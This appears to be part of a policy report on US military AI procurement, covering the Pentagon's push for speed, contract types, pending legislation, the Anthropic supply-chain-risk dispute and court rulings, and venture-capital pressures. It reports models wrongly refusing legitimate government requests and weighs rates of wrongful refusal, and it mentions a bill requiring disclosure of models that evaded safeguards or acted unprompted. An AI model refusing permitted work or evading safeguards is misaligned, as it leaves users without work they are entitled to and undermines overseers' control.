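
Some rules outlive their purpose, and a board that meets monthly can set one aside much faster than officials can rewrite a regulation. But this also makes vendors less sure which rules will apply. If a company pays for a cold-weather trial that a Pentagon policy requires, and the board excuses its rival, the company has spent the money for nothing. After a few such cases, vendors will treat policies as optional and prepare only for what the law requires.

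Congress has partly addressed this for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review such weapons before development, but it is an internal policy and officials can waive it. Toh reports that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver, including which weapons it covers, the reasons for it and how long it is expected to last.

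The directive to demand modular interfaces is the most likely to improve safety. Programme managers must make vendors provide interfaces and documentation "sufficient for third-party integration without prime contractor support". The buyer can then replace a failing model without replacing the whole system, and an independent tester can attach measuring software. Weaker vendor lock-in also gives suppliers more to lose from poor work. But frequent swaps produce untested combinations of parts, and when a combination fails, each vendor can blame another's component. Holland & Knight advise contractors to allow the required integration while protecting the core of their models, so a buyer may learn how the parts connect but little about how a vendor trained its models.

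### Is slowness the greater risk?

Hegseth justifies the programme by claiming that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum contains little evidence for this claim, but there is a strong case for it.

If an imperfect new system is held back, soldiers keep relying on what they have today, which may be an exhausted analyst watching several screens. Test results also go out of date as adversaries adapt. If an enemy can change its camouflage in days, two years of trials will show that a vehicle detector works against camouflage the enemy no longer uses. Some faults appear only in the field, where operators ignore alerts, sensors break, and people combine tools in ways no designer expected. A vendor that releases early and repairs quickly may end up with a better-tested product than one that stays in the laboratory.

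Others share the worry about delay. Bowne (2023) argues in the preface to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a thesis on military AI contracts, that the speed of public procurement can determine whether people live or die, citing the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. The Senate Appropriations Committee says in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that military operations in 2026 exposed "the lagging pace of acquisitions" and the slow use of battlefield lessons. The committee also blames thin munitions stocks and limited industrial capacity, which buying software faster would not fix.

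Whether delay is worse than error depends on the system. Suppose two months of testing would cut the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 4%. The department loses two months of the system's benefits and prevents an average of 0.06 serious faults, so the testing is worth doing if one such fault does more harm than about 33 months of use do good (2 ÷ 0.06). Few mistakes by an office assistant are that bad. A tool that recommends targets could cause that much harm by leading to one strike on the wrong building, although in a desperate war each month of use might be valuable enough to justify the risk. Hegseth makes one judgement for the whole department, even though his list of projects includes both kinds of tool.

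The argument about learning from the field also depends on someone counting the errors. Operators discover a false positive when the "tank" turns out to be a tractor, but they won't know the software missed a real tank unless someone checks. Hegseth orders metrics for speed, usage and mission impact. None of these is an error rate, although the CDAO could include one under mission impact. If it doesn't, the Pentagon will accept the risk of early fielding and learn much less than promised.

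A military can also learn from field use without deploying a system everywhere. A trial with one battalion can reveal a fault before it affects the whole force. Hegseth calls for continuous field experiments, which fit his argument well. But he also calls for rapid model updates "across all echelons", which would spread a new fault widely before anyone had learned from it.

Hegseth says that the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts safety because it sees a rival close behind. A large lead would leave time for testing, so the case for haste is strongest where the lead is small or shrinking. The size of the lead probably differs between technologies such as cheap drones and language models.

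### What different contracts let the buyer find out

If the Pentagon's incentives favour speed, it needs other ways to learn whether a vendor has cut corners. The form of contract affects how much the Pentagon can learn.

Congress created the rules on certified cost data to prevent overcharging, but the data can also show where a vendor puts its effort. A breakdown of labour costs might show that a company had forty engineers adding features and two testing them, though it wouldn't show how often the model fails in snow. Supporters of looser rules say that firms struggle to estimate the cost of investments such as software development. Toh and Gledhill reply that companies make these estimates anyway and can charge the government for complying. Vendors clearly care about the rules, since TransDigm, a spare parts supplier, arranged for 95% of its military contracts to fall below the disclosure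 threshold between January 2017 and June 2019.

The commercial-item label removes this source of information. Other customers' use partly tests a general-purpose language model, but a company that manages its supply chain with Palantir's software does not test how well the Maven Smart System finds a rocket launcher under netting. Officials may still assume that other customers have tested the product. The Army also licenses Maven rather than owning it. Toh thinks this may save money in the short term but gives the military less reason to develop the skills to understand the system's risks.

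The terms of other transaction agreements are negotiated. Toh and Gledhill, citing GAO, put awards through them at $1.8 billion in 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. Because the terms are open, a well-prepared official can ask for raw test results, access to the model, and the right to have a third party examine it. A rushed official may forget, and the agreement won't include the standard clauses of an ordinary contract by default. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at commercial AI firms and found that they preferred flexible, negotiated contracts that were quick to award, and disliked fixed requirements and rules they didn't know from commercial work. The Pentagon may therefore reach some good vendors only through these agreements, which Bowne wants it to use more. But his study is about what attracts vendors, and a contract can attract them partly because it demands less evidence.

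The Army chose Microsoft to develop the headset under a $22 billion other transaction agreement in 2018, without first defining what users would accept. But prototypes did reveal problems. A congressman disclosed that most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. By October 2025, the Army had spent about $1.5 billion of the $22 billion.

Buyers also need rights to what they have paid for. Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data* explains that "data rights" in defence contracts cover the government's licence to use software, technical data, documentation and outputs. Without documentation, a tester can measure how often a model fails but will have trouble finding out why. Toh describes a battlefield communications system that Anduril, Palantir and other companies are building for the Army. The Army's chief technology officer called it a "black box"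 and found that the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army says it has since mitigated the problems.

A related question is whether a vendor may train its model on the military's data. Doing so would help the vendor correct faults that appear in service. But it could also strengthen lock-in by giving that vendor an advantage no rival could match, unless the Pentagon shares the data with competitors.

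The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has put some useful rights for buyers into a standard clause for language models, effective from 19 October 2026. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says the clause covers notices of model changes and incidents, the return and deletion of data, and planning for a change of supplier. The contractor must comply even if another company controls the underlying model. A notice of a model change tells the buyer when to test again, which would be valuable to a military unit receiving a new model every few months. However, GSA narrowed the clause after industry criticism, so that it no longer covers products in which the language model is incidental, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*.

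### What Congress has enacted

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, reduced the cost information the Pentagon can require from vendors. According to Toh, it raised the threshold for certified cost data from $2 million to $10 million and exempted nontraditional contractors entirely. The audit office had estimated that fewer than 1% of Pentagon and NASA contracts required such data even before the change. For AI, the exemption probably matters more than the threshold, because many technology firms count as nontraditional and the largest AI contracts are worth far more than $10 million. The Senate's earlier bill would also have let officials skip the prototype and go straight to large-scale production under an other transaction agreement, but Toh does not mention that proposal in his account of the final text.

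The same act requires more evidence in other areas. Intelligence agencies, several of which belong to the Pentagon, must track how well their AI performs, including its safety, and develop testing standards for publicly available models. They must also draft model contract terms on data rights and on connecting different vendors' software, but are not required to use the terms. The Pentagon must produce a framework for security risks such as tampering with training data. Toh welcomes these provisions but thinks their value depends on whether agencies turn words like "safety" into specifications.

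Congress had not passed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 by 17 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The House passed its version on 22 July, but the Senate's version stalled after a vote to begin debate failed. The House bill would create a programme to track and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This would supply some of the error records missing from Hegseth's metrics. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House also wants a framework for rapid deployment of new models, which would cover security authorisation and governance as well as speed.

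The House and Senate bills for the FY2027 NDAA would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). These rights generally let the Pentagon share a vendor's material with another contractor for government work but not for commercial use. That could help independent testers. Field notes that the Senate's version is narrower and does not settle how the rights would apply to subcontractors. She discusses the change together with "right to repair", a reform that would help the services fix their own equipment. The chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubted that major right-to-repair changes would reach the final act, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

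A separate Senate bill deals directly with what AI companies must disclose. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. As Vincent describes it, the bill would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. These companies would have to:

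- report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), within 72 hours of discovery;
- report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the issue is material;
- certify at least every 90 days that the information they have given remains accurate and complete.

Vendors would also disclose who has access to the weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have a reason to keep better logs and investigate odd behaviour. But the seven-day period starts only when a company decides an issue is material, which gives it a reason to delay deciding. And if vendors meet the 30-day criterion, a new model could enter service and be replaced between two certifications.

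The $100 million threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance. It would probably cover the four AI companies that each won contracts worth up to $200 million in 2025, but not a start-up with a $20 million contract for software that guides a drone to its target, where a fault could kill someone more directly.

The bill was still a proposal when Vincent wrote on 8 October. Congress returned from the November elections with the authorisation act and the defence budget unfinished, so it has little time for other defence bills. Any bill it has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers and, according to Legal 500, have promised close scrutiny of Pentagon contracts, so Congress may be more receptive if the sponsors reintroduce the bill.

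### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's Ministry of Defence puts duties on its own staff through *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), a mandatory directive for its AI projects known as JSP 936. Teams must consider ethical risks, safety and security throughout a system's life, and each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Vendors encounter these rules when project teams request evidence in contracts. A vendor that expects such requests has a reason to test early. Collecting the evidence takes time, though, and any delay harms British soldiers just as it does American ones.

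NATO buys some shared systems, but its members buy most of the alliance's equipment. In 2021 the allies adopted six principles for responsible use of AI. One of them, governability, includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments and set no test that a vendor has to pass. NATO has also shown that it values speed. When it bought a version of Maven from Palantir in 2025, its procurement agency announced that the purchase had taken only six months from requirement to contract and was among the fastest in the alliance's history.

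The European Union's AI Act (2024) does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion does not cover a police force's use of a military surveillance system. Many police and border systems count as high-risk under the Act, so they must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. A vendor that sells the same high-risk product to police forces and armies must prepare evidence that it meets these requirements, and an army could ask to see that evidence at little extra cost. The Act does not require this evidence from a vendor that sells only to armies, so it will exist only if a military buyer requires it.

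## How vendors compete, and the dispute over usage limits

Companies that sell AI to armed forces compete mainly on qualities a buyer can compare before signing a contract: capability, speed of delivery, price, security clearance, integration with the buyer's other systems, and permissiveness (how few usage limits they set).

| Vendors compete on | What the buyer can see before award | What it often learns only later |
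|---|---|---|
| Capability | Demonstrations, benchmark scores, results on the buyer's own test set | Errors on data unlike the test set |
| Speed of delivery | Promised dates, past deliveries | Whether the vendor cut testing to meet the date |
| Price | The bid | The cost of updates, retraining and leaving |
| Security clearance | Clearances and authorisations already held | Leaks and compromised subcontractors |
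| Integration | Documented interfaces, a trial connection | How far staff have come to depend on the product |
| Permissiveness | The usage policy and contract terms | Tasks that the model refuses in rare cases |

The buyer can check price and permissiveness by reading the bid. Permissiveness is also easy to offer, since a company can accept a clause in an afternoon, while halving an error rate may take months of engineering. If a buyer starts to reward permissiveness, vendors can match one another quickly, and any vendor that refuses will stand out.

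A company needs security clearance to do classified work. Before granting it, the government examines the company's owners, staff and security, but not how often its model makes mistakes. Because clearance can take a long time to get, it also protects vendors that already have it from newer rivals with better products.

Integration can matter more than the choice of model. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes an official who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which could not connect to an inbox or let users build agents. This is one person's impression, but it helps explain why vendors work so hard to connect their products to the customer's data.

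### Lock-in after the award

Once a system is in use, a rival product has to be better by enough to cover the cost of switching. Suppose an army expects to use its next system for four years, and switching would cost $12m in data transfer, retraining and new validation. The rival's product would have to be worth at least $3m a year more than the current one to justify the switch. The current vendor could skip updates or leave known faults unrepaired with little risk to its contract, as long as the gap stayed below $3m a year.

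Modular contracts reduce the cost of switching. If standard interfaces cut it to $4m, the current vendor can fall only $1m a year behind a rival before the army would gain by switching. Repeated competitions give rivals more chances but work poorly where switching is expensive. If switching costs $12m and the army expects to change supplier again in two years, a rival must be worth $6m a year more than the current vendor. Rivals that see the same company win every contest will stop paying to bid. Frequent contests also give a vendor less time to recover the cost of improvements, so it may put off slow work such as collecting winter test images.

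The Maven Smart System is a partial example of a modular purchase. Palantir's platform used Claude as a component, and the Pentagon later replaced Claude without replacing Palantir. The model supplier therefore faced competition, but the Pentagon remained as dependent on the platform as before.

### Anthropic and the two uses it refused

Anthropic was well placed in this market in 2025. It was the first developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to put them on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, one of four such awards that year (U.S. District Court for the Northern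 District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

Anthropic supplied national security users with Claude Gov, a version of Claude with looser terms of use than the commercial product. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets by itself.

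In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth's January memorandum later required the same of every AI vendor. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March.

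Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while invoking the Act would treat it as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

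The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Liang (2026) notes in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* that OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February.

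The talks continued even then. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

### Who decides how the military uses a model

The Pentagon argues that a supplier must not hold a veto over lawful military decisions. Congress and the courts set the limits on what armed forces may do, and voters can remove the politicians in charge, whereas Anthropic is unelected. It can also be unclear what a usage limit covers. A missile-defence system may have to fire within seconds, before a person can approve each shot. Lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare, and a commander can't wait for them to settle it. Michael said in a court declaration that, according to Anthropic's leaders, the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic was offering flexibility,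 but a commander would see having to ask the company for permission as a veto.

The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic would enforce its limits through the model itself. According to the federal appeals court's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court describes a 2025 case in which the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The appeals court also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. The California court traced that dispute to an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, and found that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company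 had no objection.

These worries are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to bar its contractors from using Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The best argument for barring contractors from using Claude is that they build models into what they sell, so the Pentagon could inherit limits it never accepted. Michael argued along these lines on CNBC on 20 November, in remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That is a much broader set of uses than the two the company refused in the negotiations.

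Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given the harm a mistake could do, and that the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. A developer knows things about its model that a buyer doesn't. In Akerlof's used-car market, the owners of bad cars keep quiet about the defects, whereas Anthropic told a customer that its product was unfit for a use the customer wanted. Anthropic also presents itself as a safety-minded company, so this candour has some commercial value.

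A performance requirement would address a technical objection better than a ban would. The contract could set a maximum rate of wrong identifications, specify the test conditions, and allow the use once a model met the standard. The Pentagon could then base its decision on evidence.

The objection to mass surveillance would remain however accurate the models became. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance of Americans that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold travel, phone and purchase records but lack the staff to combine them for millions of people. A language model could let it do so quickly, perhaps without breaking any rule. The counter-argument is that Congress should close such gaps, because a company's terms bind only its own customers and the company can change them. Until Congress acts, though, a supplier's refusal may be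 one of the few limits in place.

### The terms other vendors accepted

In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon was "safety theater". He wrote this about a competitor on the day it replaced his company, so his criticism deserves somewhat less weight. The Pentagon's May agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies cover "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

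How much these terms restrain the Pentagon depends on how they work. A contractual ban like Anthropic's gives the vendor a legal claim if the customer breaks it, but the vendor has to find out first. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. Anthropic therefore relied on the Pentagon to follow the ban.

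The Pentagon already has to obey the law, so its promise to use a model lawfully adds little. If a contract also refers to Pentagon policy, officials can loosen the terms by changing the policy, unless the contract specifies which version applies. Officials can also waive some policies, such as the directive on autonomous weapons.

A technical layer can stop a request, but a vendor that controls the layer has the same power that the Pentagon refused to leave with Anthropic. If the Pentagon controls it instead, the vendor has to rely on the Pentagon to leave it switched on.

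A vendor that builds in such restrictions now also runs a legal risk. The appeals court held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the statute's sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that this reasoning could reach any supplier able to alter its product before or after delivery. A rival's safety filter would seem to count as manipulation too, in which case the rival is protected mainly by the Pentagon being content with its terms.

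### Moving classified work off Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. According to Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, the Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks with the company collapsed.

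Replacing one component took more than six months, even on the direct orders of the president and the defence secretary. A programme office that had merely found a better model would have far less power to force such a change. The change also burdened contractors. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products and had no clear guidance on what the ban covered.

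Michael said that, quite apart from the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because the leading company can change from month to month. Having several suppliers makes a buyer's threat to leave more credible, but it also requires more validation, since someone has to test every model for every task it might take over.

The Pentagon also had to get the new models onto classified networks. Admission reportedly used to take 18 months or more and now takes under three months. If that is right, competition after award has become much more realistic, because a rival can now start work soon enough to threaten the current supplier.

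The effect on safety depends on which step became shorter. Admission involves vetting the company, authorising the cloud service that hosts the model, testing the model, and installing it. Much of the old delay may have been time spent in a queue, which the Pentagon could remove without losing any evidence, but less time for testing would be a real loss. The two figures also may not be comparable, because Anthropic's 18 months were for its facility clearance, which some of the companies in the May agreements, such as Microsoft, presumably already had after years of selling to the military. The number of days testers spent on each model, before and after the change, would be more informative than the total.

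### The two court rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts ruled in opposite directions, partly because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
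| What that party might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Outcome | Set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The Pentagon had backed away from its claim of a "backdoor" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining concern was that it did not trust the company. Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that the designation broke the statute. She left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

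The appeals court majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry about models Anthropic had not yet trained. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges reasoned that the company was willing and able to enforce its limits through training, so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, whereas Anthropic is an American company that built its restrictions openly.

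Both courts inferred the Pentagon's motive from timing. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon expanded its business with it, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Lin noted that the usage limits had also been in place for years, and that nobody at the Pentagon mentioned a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public. The refusal and the publicity came within days of each other, so the dates alone don't show which one motivated the Pentagon.

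The government needs only one valid designation, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

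Courts rarely grant rehearing requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, also expects a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. The full court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal the California ruling.

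### Permissiveness and reliability

Usage limits determine which tasks a model may do, and reliability is how rarely it fails at them, so a vendor's limits don't measure how safe its model is. Suppose vendor A's targeting model misidentifies 30 of every 1,000 objects, and its terms require a person to check each result. Vendor B's model misidentifies 10, and its terms allow any lawful use. If human checks catch nine errors in ten, A's customers act on 3 wrong identifications per 1,000. B's customers act on 1 if they check the results and 10 if they don't, so B's terms permit the most dangerous of these uses even though its model is more reliable.

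The companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms may therefore have models as reliable as Claude, or more so. Michael said publicly that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both. Users' preferences are worth knowing, but they can't replace counts of false positives and misses as a measure of reliability. He was probably also comparing new releases with an older version of Claude.

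The dispute mainly affects vendors' incentive to permit more uses of their models. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. Other vendors have probably noticed, but their conclusions should depend on which court was right about the Pentagon's motive. If the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused the clause, a vendor can protect itself by accepting it, but if the Pentagon was punishing public criticism, a vendor might be able to keep some limits by negotiating quietly. In either case, the Pentagon did not penalise Anthropic for Claude's error rate, so the penalty gives vendors no direct reason to make their models more or less reliable.

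The dispute may discourage vendors from disclosing what they train their models to refuse. Anthropic had described its restrictions openly, and the appeals court relied on its admissions. A vendor that fears the same treatment has a reason to say less, and the Pentagon would then know less about how that vendor's models will behave in an operation.

Testing can replace some of that information. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before anyone uses it, with prompts that imitate real work. But small tests miss rare faults. If a model wrongly refuses one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind, a test with 500 such requests has about a 61% chance of producing no refusals. With 3,000 requests, that chance falls to about 5%. The same problem applies to models from companies that accept every lawful use, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also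 refuse some legitimate ones. To guard against a system that fails to engage, the Pentagon would need to set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals for every vendor and test enough requests to measure it.

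## Investors, employees, reputation and careers

Vendors and officials also respond to people who are not parties to the contract. A start-up depends on investors to fund next year's wages, an AI laboratory depends on engineers who could easily work elsewhere, and a procurement official has future employers to consider.

### What venture investors need

Many defence start-ups rely on venture capital, money that funds invest in young companies in return for shares they hope to sell at a large profit. In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, the political theorist Schwarz (2025) argues that this model is a poor fit for armed forces. She points out that a fund usually has to sell its shares within 10 to 12 years and earns most of its profit from a few companies. She cites an estimate that 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns.

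Suppose a fund puts $1m into each of 100 companies and aims to triple its money. If six companies produce 60% of the returns, they must bring in $180m, or $30m each, while the other 94 average about $1.3m. The fund therefore wants every company to have a chance of growing thirtyfold. Now suppose one company is certain to return $3m if it spends an extra year on testing. If it skips the tests, it has a 10% chance of returning $50m and a 90% chance of returning nothing. Skipping the tests returns $5m on average, so the fund prefers it. The most the fund can lose on that company is $1m, however much harm a faulty product does to soldiers or bystanders.

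According to Schwarz, defence start-ups have to grow even faster than others. Investors may get back 10 or 15 times their money when a larger company buys a software start-up, but normally only one or two times when it buys a defence start-up. So investors in defence need the start-up to grow 50- to 100-fold and sell its shares on the stock market, which only about 1% of start-ups do.

Timing adds to the pressure. Start-ups raise money in rounds, and investors expect the company to be worth more each time. Schwarz's article puts the rounds 12 to 18 months apart, while her later essay in *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* (Schwarz, 2026) gives investors' timeline as 18 to 24 months. She quotes two founders of the Pentagon's innovation unit, who say that most of the Pentagon took 18 to 24 months to finalise a contract. Many start-ups therefore have to raise money before they know whether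 the military will buy anything. In the meantime they need other signs of progress, such as a public demonstration, a prototype award or early use by a combat unit. Six months of cold-weather trials would take up a third to a half of a 12-to-18-month gap and might produce bad news just before the next round.

Investors have also pushed the Pentagon to buy faster. In June 2023, 13 venture firms and defence companies, including Palantir and Anduril, wrote to the defence secretary asking for procurement reforms. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms in the field, spent $1 million on lobbying that year. These firms have a financial interest in reform but could still be right about the need for it, and Schwarz concedes that defence might benefit from more agility. But a reform designed around funding rounds will shorten useful tests as readily as it cuts needless paperwork.

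### The current boom

Garfinkle (2026), in *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter*, reports that venture funds made 269 defence investments in the third quarter of 2026, worth more than twice the previous quarter's total. The figures come from the research firm PitchBook and depend heavily on which companies it counts. For the first half of 2026, ClearanceJobs cites a PitchBook total of $35.6 billion that includes "defense-adjacent" firms, while Defence Online (2026) cites a PitchBook total of $12.3 billion. Both report steep growth. In Europe, where the sums are smaller, defence received 11.1% of all venture investment, according to Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026).

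Valuations have risen too. *The defense tech boom has become a bubble* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that early-stage defence start-ups have raised money at valuations of 17 to 50 times their revenue. At the top of that range, investors value a company with $2m of revenue at $100m, and its managers must then justify that valuation at the next funding round. Aidan Madigan-Curtis, a partner at the venture firm Eclipse, told Garfinkle that many "tourist investors" may care most about who invested last time. Shonnel Malani of the investment firm Advent, quoted in UA.News' *Private equity investment in defense technology reaches $4 billion*, says valuations increasingly rest on technological promise instead of revenue or orders. If they are right, officials should not take a large funding round as evidence that a product works, because the investors may not have checked whether it does.

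Some investors are now scrutinising defence start-ups more closely. An analyst cited by Ruitenberg (2026), in *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025*, said start-ups would have to prove in 2026 that they could turn funding into production at scale. This pressure could improve safety, because a company making thousands of drones will find faults that never appeared in five hand-built ones, but it could also lead the company to ship the drones before looking for those faults.

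### How founders reply

Brian Schimpf, the chief executive of Anduril, agreed in June that there was "a bit of a bubble" and said that raising money at high prices creates expectations a company may not be able to meet. His co-founder Trae Stephens, who is also a partner at a venture firm, blames funds for bidding against one another. He warns that a start-up can spend millions of dollars a month without having a production contract. Such a supplier could close while the military is still using its drones, leaving nobody to correct their faults.

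Venture capital pays for things the Pentagon has been slow to fund. It keeps companies in business through the "valley of death", the long wait between a working prototype and a large military order. Without it, some good products would disappear before any soldier could use them. A well-funded company can also afford more tests, if its managers choose to run them.

Anduril's record shows why people disagree about fast development. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises failures that Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. Two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests that month, and a different drone crashed in Oregon in August and started a 22-acre fire. More than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software stopped because they did not follow their instructions. One Altius fell 2.4 kilometres, according to Defence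 Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

Anduril replied that "we do fail … a lot", and that failures in testing are an unavoidable part of development. Schimpf told Semafor that people in an industry facing disruption look for ways to undermine the newcomer. The company has a point about testing, since a crash over an empty range is a low-risk way to discover a fault, and a vendor that never has a crash may not be testing hard enough.

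The argument would be stronger with a failure rate. Anduril's spokesperson said the Altius had logged more than 2,000 hours in tests and deployments but, as DroneXL (2025) notes, gave no success rate. If flights averaged an hour, 20 failures would mean a failure rate of about 1%, and 400 would mean about 20%. A buyer also needs to know whether the rate is falling, which would show whether the company is learning from its crashes.

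Schwarz's account of the incentives is convincing, but she does not measure whether venture-backed products fail more often than others. One of her examples comes from medicine, where regulators let Babylon Health, an AI company that has since closed, keep rolling out a system with well-known limitations, partly because they expected the technology to improve. Large established companies also fail, as Microsoft did with the Army's headset. Nobody can yet say how much of the problems in military AI comes from venture capital.

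### Employees

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google chose not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. Google has since removed the weapons restriction from its principles, as The Next Web reported in *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

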